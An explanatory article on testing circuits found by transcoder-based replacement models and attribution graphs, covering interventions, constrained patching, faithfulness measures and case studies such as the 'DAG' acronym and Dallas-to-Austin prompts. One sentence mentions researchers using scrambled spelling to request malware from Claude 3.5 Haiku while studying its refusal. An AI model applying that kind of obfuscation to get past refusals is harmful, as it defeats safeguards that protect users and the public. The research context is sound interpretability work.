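# Testing Circuits Found in Replacement Models by Intervening on the Original Network

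## Replacement models and the claims they produce

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design a network's training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody knows in advance what computation will result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the difference between what such systems can do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap".

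Researchers train a replacement model, which is a copy of the network with some of its parts replaced by sparser, more readable ones. They then search the copy for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together account for some behaviour. A circuit found this way is a hypothesis about the original network. Researchers usually test it by suppressing or amplifying the circuit's parts in the original network and checking whether the predicted changes follow.

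*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) developed much of the approach on small language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, extended it to an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method grew out of an ambition to explain a network's mechanisms completely. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from that ambition towards work with more immediate uses in AI safety (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

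### The original network and its parts

Most of the networks studied here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn adds to the numbers in that list, and the running total at each token's position is called the residual stream.

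Each layer usually has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, then copies over a linearly transformed version of whatever it finds at the positions with high weight. The MLP part (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, passing the residual stream through a wide row of simple nonlinear units, the neurons. For a single position, in a notation slightly simpler than the one Dunefsky and colleagues use, a layer computes

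$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads. Both parts only ever add. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier layers have written into it, and this is what makes it possible to ask how much one component contributed to another. Before each part, the network also rescales the stream by dividing it by a measure of its own size, a step called normalization. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

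Neurons would be the natural units for a circuit, but most are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent different concepts then have to overlap, so each neuron responds a little to many concepts.

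### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It takes the network's activations at one place and rebuilds those same activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is a feature and has two vectors. The encoder direction determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input, and the decoder direction is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many features active at once.

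An SAE describes what the network represents at some point, but not how the network computed it. Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and wants to know how a feature in the first affects a feature in the second. The effect passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it changes from input to input. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP, predicting its output from its input through a few active features. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one is then the product of two factors. The first is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input. The second is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction, which is fixed after training.

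Transcoders make circuits easier to trace, and their features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M and tried to interpret each without knowing its source. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) covers one MLP, and its features write only to that layer's output. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues lets a feature read at one layer and write to that layer and every later one. Two equations define it:

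$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In the first equation, $x^{\ell}$ is the original network's residual stream at layer $\ell$, and the rows of the matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ are the encoder directions of that layer's features. The product $W_{enc}^{\ell} x^{\ell}$ measures how far the stream points along each direction. JumpReLU sets every result below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so $a^{\ell}$ is a long list of feature activations that are nearly all zero. In the second equation, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the CLT's estimate of $y^{\ell}$, the true output of the MLP at layer $\ell$. The matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. For example, the estimate for layer 5 adds up contributions from features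 at layers 1 to 5. Training minimizes the squared error between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%. CLTs take a lot of compute, but they produce simpler circuits. On a prompt pairing capitals with countries, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. The CLT's paths may be shorter partly because a CLT can skip steps that the original network performs.

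### From replacement model to local replacement model

A replacement model is the original network with every MLP output replaced by the transcoders' reconstruction and attention computed as before. Errors accumulate. The reconstruction at layer 1 is slightly off, so layer 2 receives an input unlike any its features were trained on, and the same happens at each later layer.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original network's. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two matched on 50% of a test set. To exclude easy cases, the set contained only tokens that the original network predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not estimate agreement on ordinary text. On the other half of the set, the replacement model favoured a different token, and a circuit that explains that token is of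 little use for explaining the original network's prediction.

The remedy is to fit the replacement model to one prompt at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, who applied the method with PLTs to the Qwen-3 family of open models, set out the procedure:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the denominators used in normalization.
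2. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs, and at every layer and position add back an error vector, equal to the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the denominators, so that they stay at their recorded values whatever else changes.

The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output on the prompt as the original network, because the error vectors cancel every mistake the transcoders make. Freezing removes the nonlinearities in attention and normalization, and the transcoders have already replaced those in the MLPs, so the only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation functions. Between one feature and the next, the model only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers.

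The same recipe works outside language. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to an image generator that produces a picture over a series of timesteps. There, the exact match holds, up to rounding error, only for the recorded prompt and timestep. The list of frozen quantities is also longer, because text and image tokens share their attention and the network adjusts its normalization with extra parameters.

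### Reading an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model's computation on its prompt. The nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each position, the error vectors and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ gives the direct contribution of $s$ to $t$. For a source feature the weight is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

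where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two. To compute $w_{s \to t}$, one takes the vectors the source feature writes, carries them forward along every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and takes the dot product with the target's encoder direction. If a feature has activation 4 and its linear weight to a later feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. Adding up all the edges into the later feature gives its value before the activation function, so the graph splits each feature's activity completely among its causes.

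Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for the word "Digital" feed features that promote a D in the correct position, features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G, and all of these feed features that promote the whole token "DAG". The word "National" has little effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the attention heads attend, which the graph cannot show because the attention patterns are frozen. Sometimes the missing attention computation is the whole explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally", and the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to that token.

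Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers need a way to find the important ones. They use influence, a score that counts indirect routes as well as direct edges. The calculation replaces every edge weight by its absolute value and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges: if half of the input to an output token comes from feature C, and 40% of the input to C comes from feature B, that path gives B an influence of 0.2 on the output. With $M$ for the matrix of rescaled edges, the total over paths of every length is

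$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Because of the absolute values, influence has no sign. A feature that strongly suppresses the answer scores as high as one that strongly promotes it.

Pruning then keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of the influence on the output, and the highest-ranked edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. In the experiments of Ameisen and colleagues, this cut the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. They chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Hanna and Ameisen used the same thresholds and also limited each graph to its 7,500 most influential features, which reduced the computation for a 14-billion-parameter model to a minute or two.

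An error node holds the part of an MLP's output that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation traced back to it stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace where the model's refusal came from. In a joint replication by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are too common for them to trace the important circuits.

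A supernode, by contrast, is a group of features that a researcher has chosen to treat as one. Three features respond to the word "Digital" in the acronym prompt, each in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues group them. They tried to automate such grouping, including by clustering features with similar decoder directions, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. A published diagram of a dozen boxes therefore depends on human judgement about which features belong together, and it also omits everything that pruning removed.

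### Why an exact match proves so little

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, but the goal is to understand the original network. The two models' outputs match exactly on the prompt because the error vectors add back whatever the transcoders miss, so the match gives no information about mechanism. If the transcoders always output zero, the error vectors would equal the full MLP outputs, and the local replacement model would still reproduce the original's output while explaining nothing about the MLPs.

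A small reconstruction error is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with no error on its training data might still have learned a different function that agrees with the original's only on that data. Research on addition gives some reason for this concern. Other researchers have presented evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show lookup-table features, each covering certain pairs of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that transcoders can match a network's behaviour on individual prompts while misrepresenting the overall structure of its representations.

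Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the replacement model and the original network respond in the same way to the same perturbation. The error vectors make the local replacement model match the original on the unperturbed prompt, but they are constants recorded on that prompt, so they don't adjust when an activation is changed. After such a change, the original's later MLPs compute new outputs, while only the features respond in the local replacement model. If the features compute something different from the MLPs, the two models' activations diverge. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve near one point and may diverge from it further away.

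Other measures of quality are easy to confuse with this one. Reconstruction accuracy measures only how close the dictionary's output is to the true MLP output on ordinary inputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction accuracy from "replacement", which is how well the whole replacement model approximates the original when it runs on its own. The paper adds that perturbations should have the same effect in both models.

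Features are sufficient if they account for the output without help from the error terms. The 50% agreement is a strict measure of sufficiency, since a single bad reconstruction anywhere can change the answer. The replacement score is a less strict measure. It is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph scored 0.61 and the PLT graph 0.37. One measure can improve without the other. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned their transcoders end to end, the replacement model's predictions moved closer to the original's, but the replacement score did not improve.

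Interpretability is how easily a person can tell what a graph's features mean and follow how they connect. A graph can be easy to read but wrong about the network, and an unpruned graph may be accurate but hard to follow.

Faithfulness also doesn't require a mechanism to be necessary for the output. Networks often run several mechanisms in parallel, and removing one may leave the answer unchanged because the others suffice. Ameisen and colleagues argue that such a mechanism is still real and worth identifying, so failing to change the output doesn't by itself refute a circuit. Anyone who proposes a circuit is still committed to predictions about which later features should rise or fall, and by roughly how much. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from a feature's presence in the network's activations to an explanation of the computation. They hold that claims near the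 top require intervening on the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.

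## How a feature is changed in the original network, and what that tests

An intervention takes two things from the replacement model: a direction in which to push the original network's activations, and a way of reading what happens to later features. The original network does the computing in between. For a transcoder feature that writes to a single layer, the procedure has six steps:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its residual stream, MLP outputs and attention patterns.
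2. Apply the feature's encoder to the recorded residual stream, which gives the feature's activation $a$.
3. Choose a new value $a'$.
4. Add the difference to the MLP's output, along the feature's decoder direction.
5. Run the remaining layers of the original network, with its own MLPs and usually with the recorded attention patterns.
6. Apply the encoders of later features to the new residual stream, read the new logits, and compare both with the first run.

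In symbols, step 4 replaces the MLP's true output $y$ with

$$y' = y + (a' - a)\, d$$

where $d$ is the decoder direction. If the feature's activation is 4 and the new value is 0, the researcher subtracts $4d$. The rest of $y$ stays as it was, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so the intervention starts from the original network's real output even where the transcoder is inaccurate.

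*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that automates these steps. A user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and the feature's new value, and the library returns the resulting logits and transcoder feature activations. It works on any prompt, even one without an attribution graph.

### Removing, reversing, amplifying and adding a feature

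Most interventions multiply the feature's activation by a steering factor. If the activation is 4, ablation (a factor of 0) subtracts $4d$ from the MLP's output, and amplification by a factor of 2 adds $4d$. Reversal (a factor of −1) subtracts $8d$, twice as much as ablation. A feature's activation is never negative on real text, so reversal puts the network in a state the feature itself could never produce. Ameisen and colleagues use it anyway, because setting features to 0 often changed the output little.

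Multiplication can't switch on an inactive feature, since any multiple of 0 is 0. To inject such a feature, the researcher has to supply a value, such as its activation on another prompt. The Dallas experiment uses both operations, suppressing features for Texas and injecting features for California.

Ablating a feature shows whether the network's answer on this prompt depends on it. Injecting a feature shows whether it can produce an effect, but not whether the network was using it.

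Injection can also be used to study features that matter because they are inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when a question names a familiar person. An attribution graph shows only active features, so the graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. They also suggest an automatic search for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would ablate each active feature in turn and list the inactive ones that turn on.

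### Features that write to many layers

A cross-layer transcoder complicates step 4, because each of its features writes to its own layer and every later one. Adding the feature's decoder vector at each of these layers as the network runs risks counting the same effect more than once.

Suppose a feature writes 1 unit to the output of layer 2 and 1 unit to the output of layer 3. In the original network, layer 3 may produce its unit only in response to the unit from layer 2. If so, when a researcher adds 1 unit at each layer, layer 3 also produces 1 of its own, so its output contains 2 units instead of 1. The excess can compound over many layers.

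Constrained patching avoids this. The researcher chooses a range of layers and takes each MLP's output from the unperturbed run, then adds the change in what the feature writes at that layer. The researcher then clamps the MLPs in the range to these precomputed values, so they can't react to the intervention. MLPs after the range run normally. In the example, a range covering layers 2 and 3 gives each layer exactly 1 extra unit.

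The drawback is that the researcher has to choose where the range ends. If it ends early, the intervention changes only part of what the feature writes, and the original network's later MLPs have to produce the remaining changes. If it runs to the last layer, the researcher has fixed every MLP output beforehand, so the experiment can't show how the network responds. Even when the range ends between these extremes, knock-on effects inside it are lost. An intermediate feature may change when its encoder reads the altered residual stream, but the MLP output that should pass the change on is clamped.

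Ameisen and colleagues used this limitation as a test. In their acronym example, features for the word "Analytics" mostly affect the answer "DAG" through intermediate features in layers 13 and later. They suppressed each "Analytics" feature over a range of layers starting at layer 1 and extended the range step by step. If the graph is right, the effect on the answer should level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range comes to include the intermediate features, and they describe this pattern.

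In most of their other tests, they tried several end layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This makes a positive result easier to get, and they call the resulting validation very coarse. One remedy is to choose the end layer for the comparison group in the same way. Friedman and Song (2026) did this in *Circuit-Diff*, using Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They edited the network's weights to change one fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and looked for features that appeared or disappeared in the attribution graph. Then they returned to the unedited network and used constrained patching to inject the features that had appeared and suppress the ones that had disappeared.

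They used the best combination of strength and end layer for each set of their features and for each equally large set chosen by influence alone. Over 24 edits, injecting the top 5% of their features typically raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the sets chosen by influence. Each logit was measured relative to the average over the vocabulary. The advantage of their method depended on the kind of intervention, since suppression lowered the old answer's logit by almost as much with the comparison sets (41.3) as with their features (42.4).

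Iterative patching lets effects spread inside the range. After changing a feature, the researcher recalculates the features that read from the affected layers, sets them to their new values, decodes them, and repeats this until the end of the range. This captures indirect effects that constrained patching overwrites. But Ameisen and colleagues argue against using it to check a graph, because errors accumulate with repeated encoding and decoding, and because the perturbation is less precise when indirect effects mix with the one being tested. The recalculated effects also come from the replacement model, whose description of the original network is being tested. Iterative patching is the default in circuit-tracer, which also offers constrained patching, so a report that a team "intervened on a feature" with the library doesn't show which method the team used.

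### What frozen attention hides

An attribution graph treats the attention patterns as fixed, and Ameisen and colleagues also hold them at their recorded values during the interventions. This makes the comparison fair, because the graph doesn't model how attention would change. But the network being tested isn't quite the original. If a feature works by changing what attention heads attend to, ablating it with frozen attention may have little or no effect, even though ablating it in the unrestricted network would have a different effect.

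A graph can leave out much of how a model reaches its answer. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text following "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct. They then found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. They guess that the features steer attention towards the right option, but say that much of this account is conjecture.

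Some newer replacement models include attention. For a small Qwen model, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia supports what the research group OpenMOSS calls Complete Replacement Models. These add sparse, readable attention units to the transcoders, and their graphs list the features that cause each unit to attend where it does. A researcher could test these causal links by letting the attention patterns change during an intervention.

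### Following a chain of three features

An invented example shows what an intervention can establish. Feature A sits in layer 2 and excites feature B in layer 5. B excites feature C in layer 9, and C raises the logit of the answer. On the prompt, A has an activation of 2, and the replacement model computes the rest as follows:

$$B = 1.5A + 0.5 = 3.5, \qquad C = 0.8B - 1 = 1.8, \qquad \text{output effect} = 2C = 3.6$$

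The constants 0.5 and −1 stand for all other inputs to B and C. If the calculation gives a negative value for either feature, that feature is inactive and its value is 0.

Ablating A lowers B to 0.5, because B's other inputs remain. C would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.6, so it becomes 0, and the output effect disappears. C was 1.8 before the ablation, so it can fall by only 1.8 and the output by only 3.6. Multiplying B's loss of 3 units along the edges would wrongly predict that C falls by 2.4 and the output by 4.8. Halving A instead would keep C above 0, leaving B at 2, C at 0.6, and the output effect at 1.2.

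The result is compatible with B carrying the whole effect, but A might also affect C by another route. Ablating A again while holding B at 3.5 tests this. In this chain, C stays at 1.8 and the output effect at 3.6, so all of A's effect passes through B. If C had fallen to 1.2 instead, some of A's effect would be bypassing B. *Path patching*, an older technique for studying circuits, relies on similar reasoning. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as restricting an intervention to one path through the network and leaving everything else untouched.

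In a real network, holding B fixed takes an extra step. After the researcher ablates A, B's encoder outputs 0.5, so the researcher adds the missing 3 units of B's decoder direction back into the output of layer 5. This restores only B's contribution as the dictionary defines it. If the layer 5 MLP's output also changed in ways that B's decoder direction doesn't describe, C may still change, and the experiment alone can't distinguish this from a second route from A to C.

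Constrained patching can produce the same numbers by accident. Suppose the clamped range runs from layer 2 to layer 6, which includes B's output. B's encoder still gives 0.5, because A's contribution is gone from the residual stream. But the layer 5 MLP is clamped to an output that still contains the original 3.5 units of B, so C doesn't change. If the range ends at layer 4, the layer 5 MLP can respond and the effect can reach C.

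| Intervention | B as its encoder reads it | B as written to the stream | C | Output effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| A ablated, range ends at layer 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A ablated, B held at 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| A ablated, range ends at layer 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The last two rows match because clamping a range that covers B holds B fixed, along with every other feature in those layers. So when the effect of "Analytics" fades as the range passes layer 13, this is evidence that the effect travels through the MLPs in those layers, but not that it travels through the "say DAG" features or any others in particular. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row might wrongly conclude that B has no influence on C.

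### Direct edges are almost certain to pass

Ameisen and colleagues warn that a result like the fall in B from 3.5 to 0.5 in the example is hardly a prediction. The edge from A to B is what A writes, carried through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads to B's encoder. To test the edge, the researcher removes what A writes and lets the change travel by the same route to the same encoder. This repeats the calculation that produced the edge, so confirmation is guaranteed if the clamped range extends to the layer where B reads. With a shorter range, the MLPs between A and B can respond and disturb the result a little, so Ameisen and colleagues say that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed".

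The real test is whether the change in B affects C. B's encoder reads the input to the MLP in layer 5, and the transcoder predicts how that MLP's output will change. The original MLP computes its output with thousands of neurons that the transcoder only approximates. Suppose these neurons compensate for the loss of A, so that the MLP's output stays the same. B's encoder would still read 0.5, as the graph predicts, but C would stay at 1.8 and the answer would not change. The graph would be wrong about the original network, but a researcher who checked only B would report that the intervention had confirmed it.

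Holding B fixed would expose the mistake. The researcher sees B at 0.5 and adds 3 units of its decoder direction, but the MLP never removed them, so C rises by 2.4, to 4.2, instead of returning to 1.8. The exact value of C matters because C would rise whether or not the MLP had removed those units.

A change in the output can also be a direct effect rather than a knock-on effect, because many features have direct edges to the answer's logit as well as indirect paths to it. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the features for Jordan raise the logit of "basketball" both directly, through attention heads alone, and through other features. When a researcher suppresses them and "basketball" becomes less likely, part of the drop comes from the direct edges and would have occurred even if the rest of the graph were wrong. Clamping all the MLPs measures that part, and the remainder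 tests the indirect paths.

Even a direct edge has limited predictive power, because a graph describes the features that were active before the intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often an intervention changes which features are active. The study used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. Across five public pairs of SAEs from consecutive layers, ablating a single feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the change in activations, measured by squared size.

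A graph that keeps the original active set misses every feature that becomes active. On one pair from Pythia-70M, a small open model, the median error of such a graph's predictions was 74% of the size of the true change. Li then added the predicted changes to every feature's score and selected the top features again, which cut the error to 12%. Most of the error came from ignoring which features switch on and off, and little came from the layer's nonlinearity. Apparently a great many inactive features need only one ablation to become active, which would make the automatic search that Ameisen and colleagues propose harder to use.

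When Li wrote the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M, the improved method did worse at predicting how strongly the network would favor the verb form that agrees with its subject, even though it had predicted the features better. Once decoded, the features switching on and off amounted to a larger change than actually occurred in the network. So in step 6 of the procedure, a researcher who sees a later feature switch off may overestimate how much the original network changed. These results come from SAEs, whose graphs have to cross a whole layer of the network, so the percentages don't apply directly to transcoders. The results also depend on the activation function. In the one pair Li tested that keeps every positive score, features crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the change. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, under which a feature jumps from 0 to its threshold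 when it becomes active, so they may have the same problem.

### Tests inside the replacement model

A researcher could run the same test without the original MLPs, by ablating a feature in the replacement model and letting the transcoders compute what follows. This checks the graph against the model it came from, and it can catch some mistakes. For example, pruning may have removed a feature that mattered, or an influence score may have ignored the floor at 0 that limited the drop in C. But no experiment inside the replacement model could reveal that the original network behaves differently. In the case where the original MLP compensates for the loss of A, the replacement model would still show C falling to 0 and the answer's support disappearing, as the graph predicts.

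Published descriptions don't always make clear which network a team intervened on. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied language models that store facts about a user and retrieve them in later conversations. They traced circuits in four Qwen-3 models for three operations: extracting a fact, deciding how to update the stored memories, and answering from them. To verify a circuit, they ablated its ten top-ranked features and measured how much the probability of the model's answer dropped, then compared this with the drop from ablating random features in the same layers. In the smallest model, the difference between the two drops was 26 percentage points for the updating decision and about 1 point or less for the other two operations. They conclude that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use them.

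In their appendix, they describe running these interventions "on the replacement model", with attention frozen. Elsewhere in it, they describe adding the decoded difference to an MLP's output during the forward pass, which sounds like a test in the original network. The phrase "on the replacement model" may come from circuit-tracer, the library they cite for their circuits. Its "ReplacementModel" object bundles the original network with its transcoders, so running an intervention "on" that object doesn't necessarily mean that the transcoders replace the MLPs.

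If the original MLPs were running, the 26 points are evidence that the circuit's features matter to the language model. If the transcoders were running in their place, the result shows only that the features matter to the replacement model. Comparing them with random features doesn't extend the result to the language model, because the random features were ablated in the replacement model too. Mao and colleagues report that the replacement model's most likely token agreed with the original's on at least 97% of prompts on average at every model size, but they measured this only in runs with no features removed.

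### How independent the test is

An intervention in the original network still depends partly on the replacement model, because the researcher pushes along a direction that came from the transcoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) consider whether this makes the test circular. They mainly criticize a different technique, which translates a network's activations into English and judges the translation by how well another model can rebuild the activations from it. A sentence can pass that test by identifying an activation, even if it says something false about what the activation does. They use interventions on circuits as an example of a better standard, because the explanation is separate from the check.

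They accept that the standard has a weakness, since an explanation read off a transcoder holds for the original network only if the transcoder is faithful to it. They compare this to biologists who study a convenient species and assume that their conclusions apply to another. But the original network produces the answer in an intervention test, so they argue that a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear. This makes the test partly independent of the transcoder. They describe the problem as "reduced and not removed" because the features being manipulated still belong to the transcoder.

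The argument is sound for knock-on effects but needs qualifying for direct edges. An intervention can expose a wrong prediction only where the original network's own computation can affect the result. For the direct edge from A to B, it has almost no effect, because the prediction and the result both come from the transcoder's vectors and the same frozen attention. The intervention tests the prediction against the original network when that network's own MLPs respond to the change and their response reaches the output.

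Readings of later features are also less independent of the transcoder than readings of the output. The transcoder's encoder computes the value of C, and Li's results show that such values can exaggerate what happened in the network. The logits come from the original network alone, but they give less information about the pathway that produced the answer, which makes it hard to confirm a particular mechanism. Two different circuits may predict the same change in the answer, and as Šekrst and Geld point out, a test based on behaviour can't distinguish between mechanisms that always produce the same behaviour. A strong intervention may even produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

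## Case studies of single prompts

Much of the evidence that attribution graphs describe real mechanisms comes from case studies, in which researchers trace the graph for a single prompt and then intervene on its supernodes in the original network. Anthropic published the best-known cases in two companion papers in March 2025. The methods paper by Ameisen and colleagues covers an acronym, a fact about Michael Jordan and an addition problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and covers a wider range of behaviour, including poetry and refusals.

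### Separate pathways

In the acronym case, whose answer is "DAG", the features for each word's initial, such as "say D_" and "say _A", lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG". Ameisen and colleagues reversed each supernode in turn, with a steering factor of −1, and measured how much of its original activation every other supernode kept. Reversing a word's features lowered the features for that word's initial. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also lowered "say DA_", as the graph predicts. The first result was close to certain in advance, because a direct edge connects a word's features to those for its initial. The second is better evidence for the graph, since at least part of the effect should travel through the features for the initials.

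Some supernodes mattered less than their place in the diagram suggests. Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" barely changed the answer's logit. "Say _A" did affect it at a factor of −5, which subtracts six times the feature's natural contribution. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to "say _A" containing one feature while "say D_" contains six, and partly to "say _A" acting on the answer only indirectly, through "say DA_". Both explanations are reasonable, but the simplified diagram doesn't show that one supernode needs an intervention three times as strong as another.

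The Jordan case tests whether two pathways are separate. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In the graph, "plays" and "sport" lead to features that promote sports in general, while the name leads to basketball features that raise "basketball" and lower "football". Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the answer's logit and a comparatively small effect on the other supernode. The small effect is better evidence that the pathways are separate, because a crude disturbance of the network could also have lowered the logit.

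The label "Michael Jordan" is loose. The supernode includes features for "Michael" and for other celebrities, and a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name. The experiment supports a claim about what this group does on one prompt, but not about any single feature in it.

For addition, Ameisen and colleagues switched to Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the patterns were clearer. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one pathway in the graph computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup-table feature, "_6 + _9", which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. The two pathways combine to give 95.

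Reversing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit pathway and left the estimate mostly intact. Reversing the features for either number's rough size did the opposite. With "_6" suppressed, the network confidently answered 98, which would fit a simple explanation: it keeps the tens digit and adds 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should produce 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the network answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and caution against reading too much into such "numerology".

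They are right to be wary, because the simple reading isn't part of the graph. The graph implies that the network will lose the correct last digit but keep the approximate size, which happened both times. It doesn't imply which wrong digit will replace the 5, so 98 is weaker confirmation than it looks and 91 is only weak counterevidence.

A second test of the same lookup-table feature allowed a more specific prediction. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature is also active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so calculating the publication year again requires adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When they replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. If the injected features represent adding 9 and 9, the year should end in 8, so any other final digit would have counted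 against that interpretation. They also found that suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the answer. Most of its influence came through the sum features, so the experiment also tested indirect effects.

### Replacing an intermediate step

The best-known substitution uses a prompt that asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". Although a network could get this right by memorising similar sentences, in the graph features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates "say a capital", and the two routes meet in "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does reason in two steps, although a shortcut operates alongside them.

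The researchers first clamped each supernode to a negative multiple of its value. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the network named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" produced completions that were not capitals. These wrong answers are informative because each still fits the part of the question that the researchers did not suppress.

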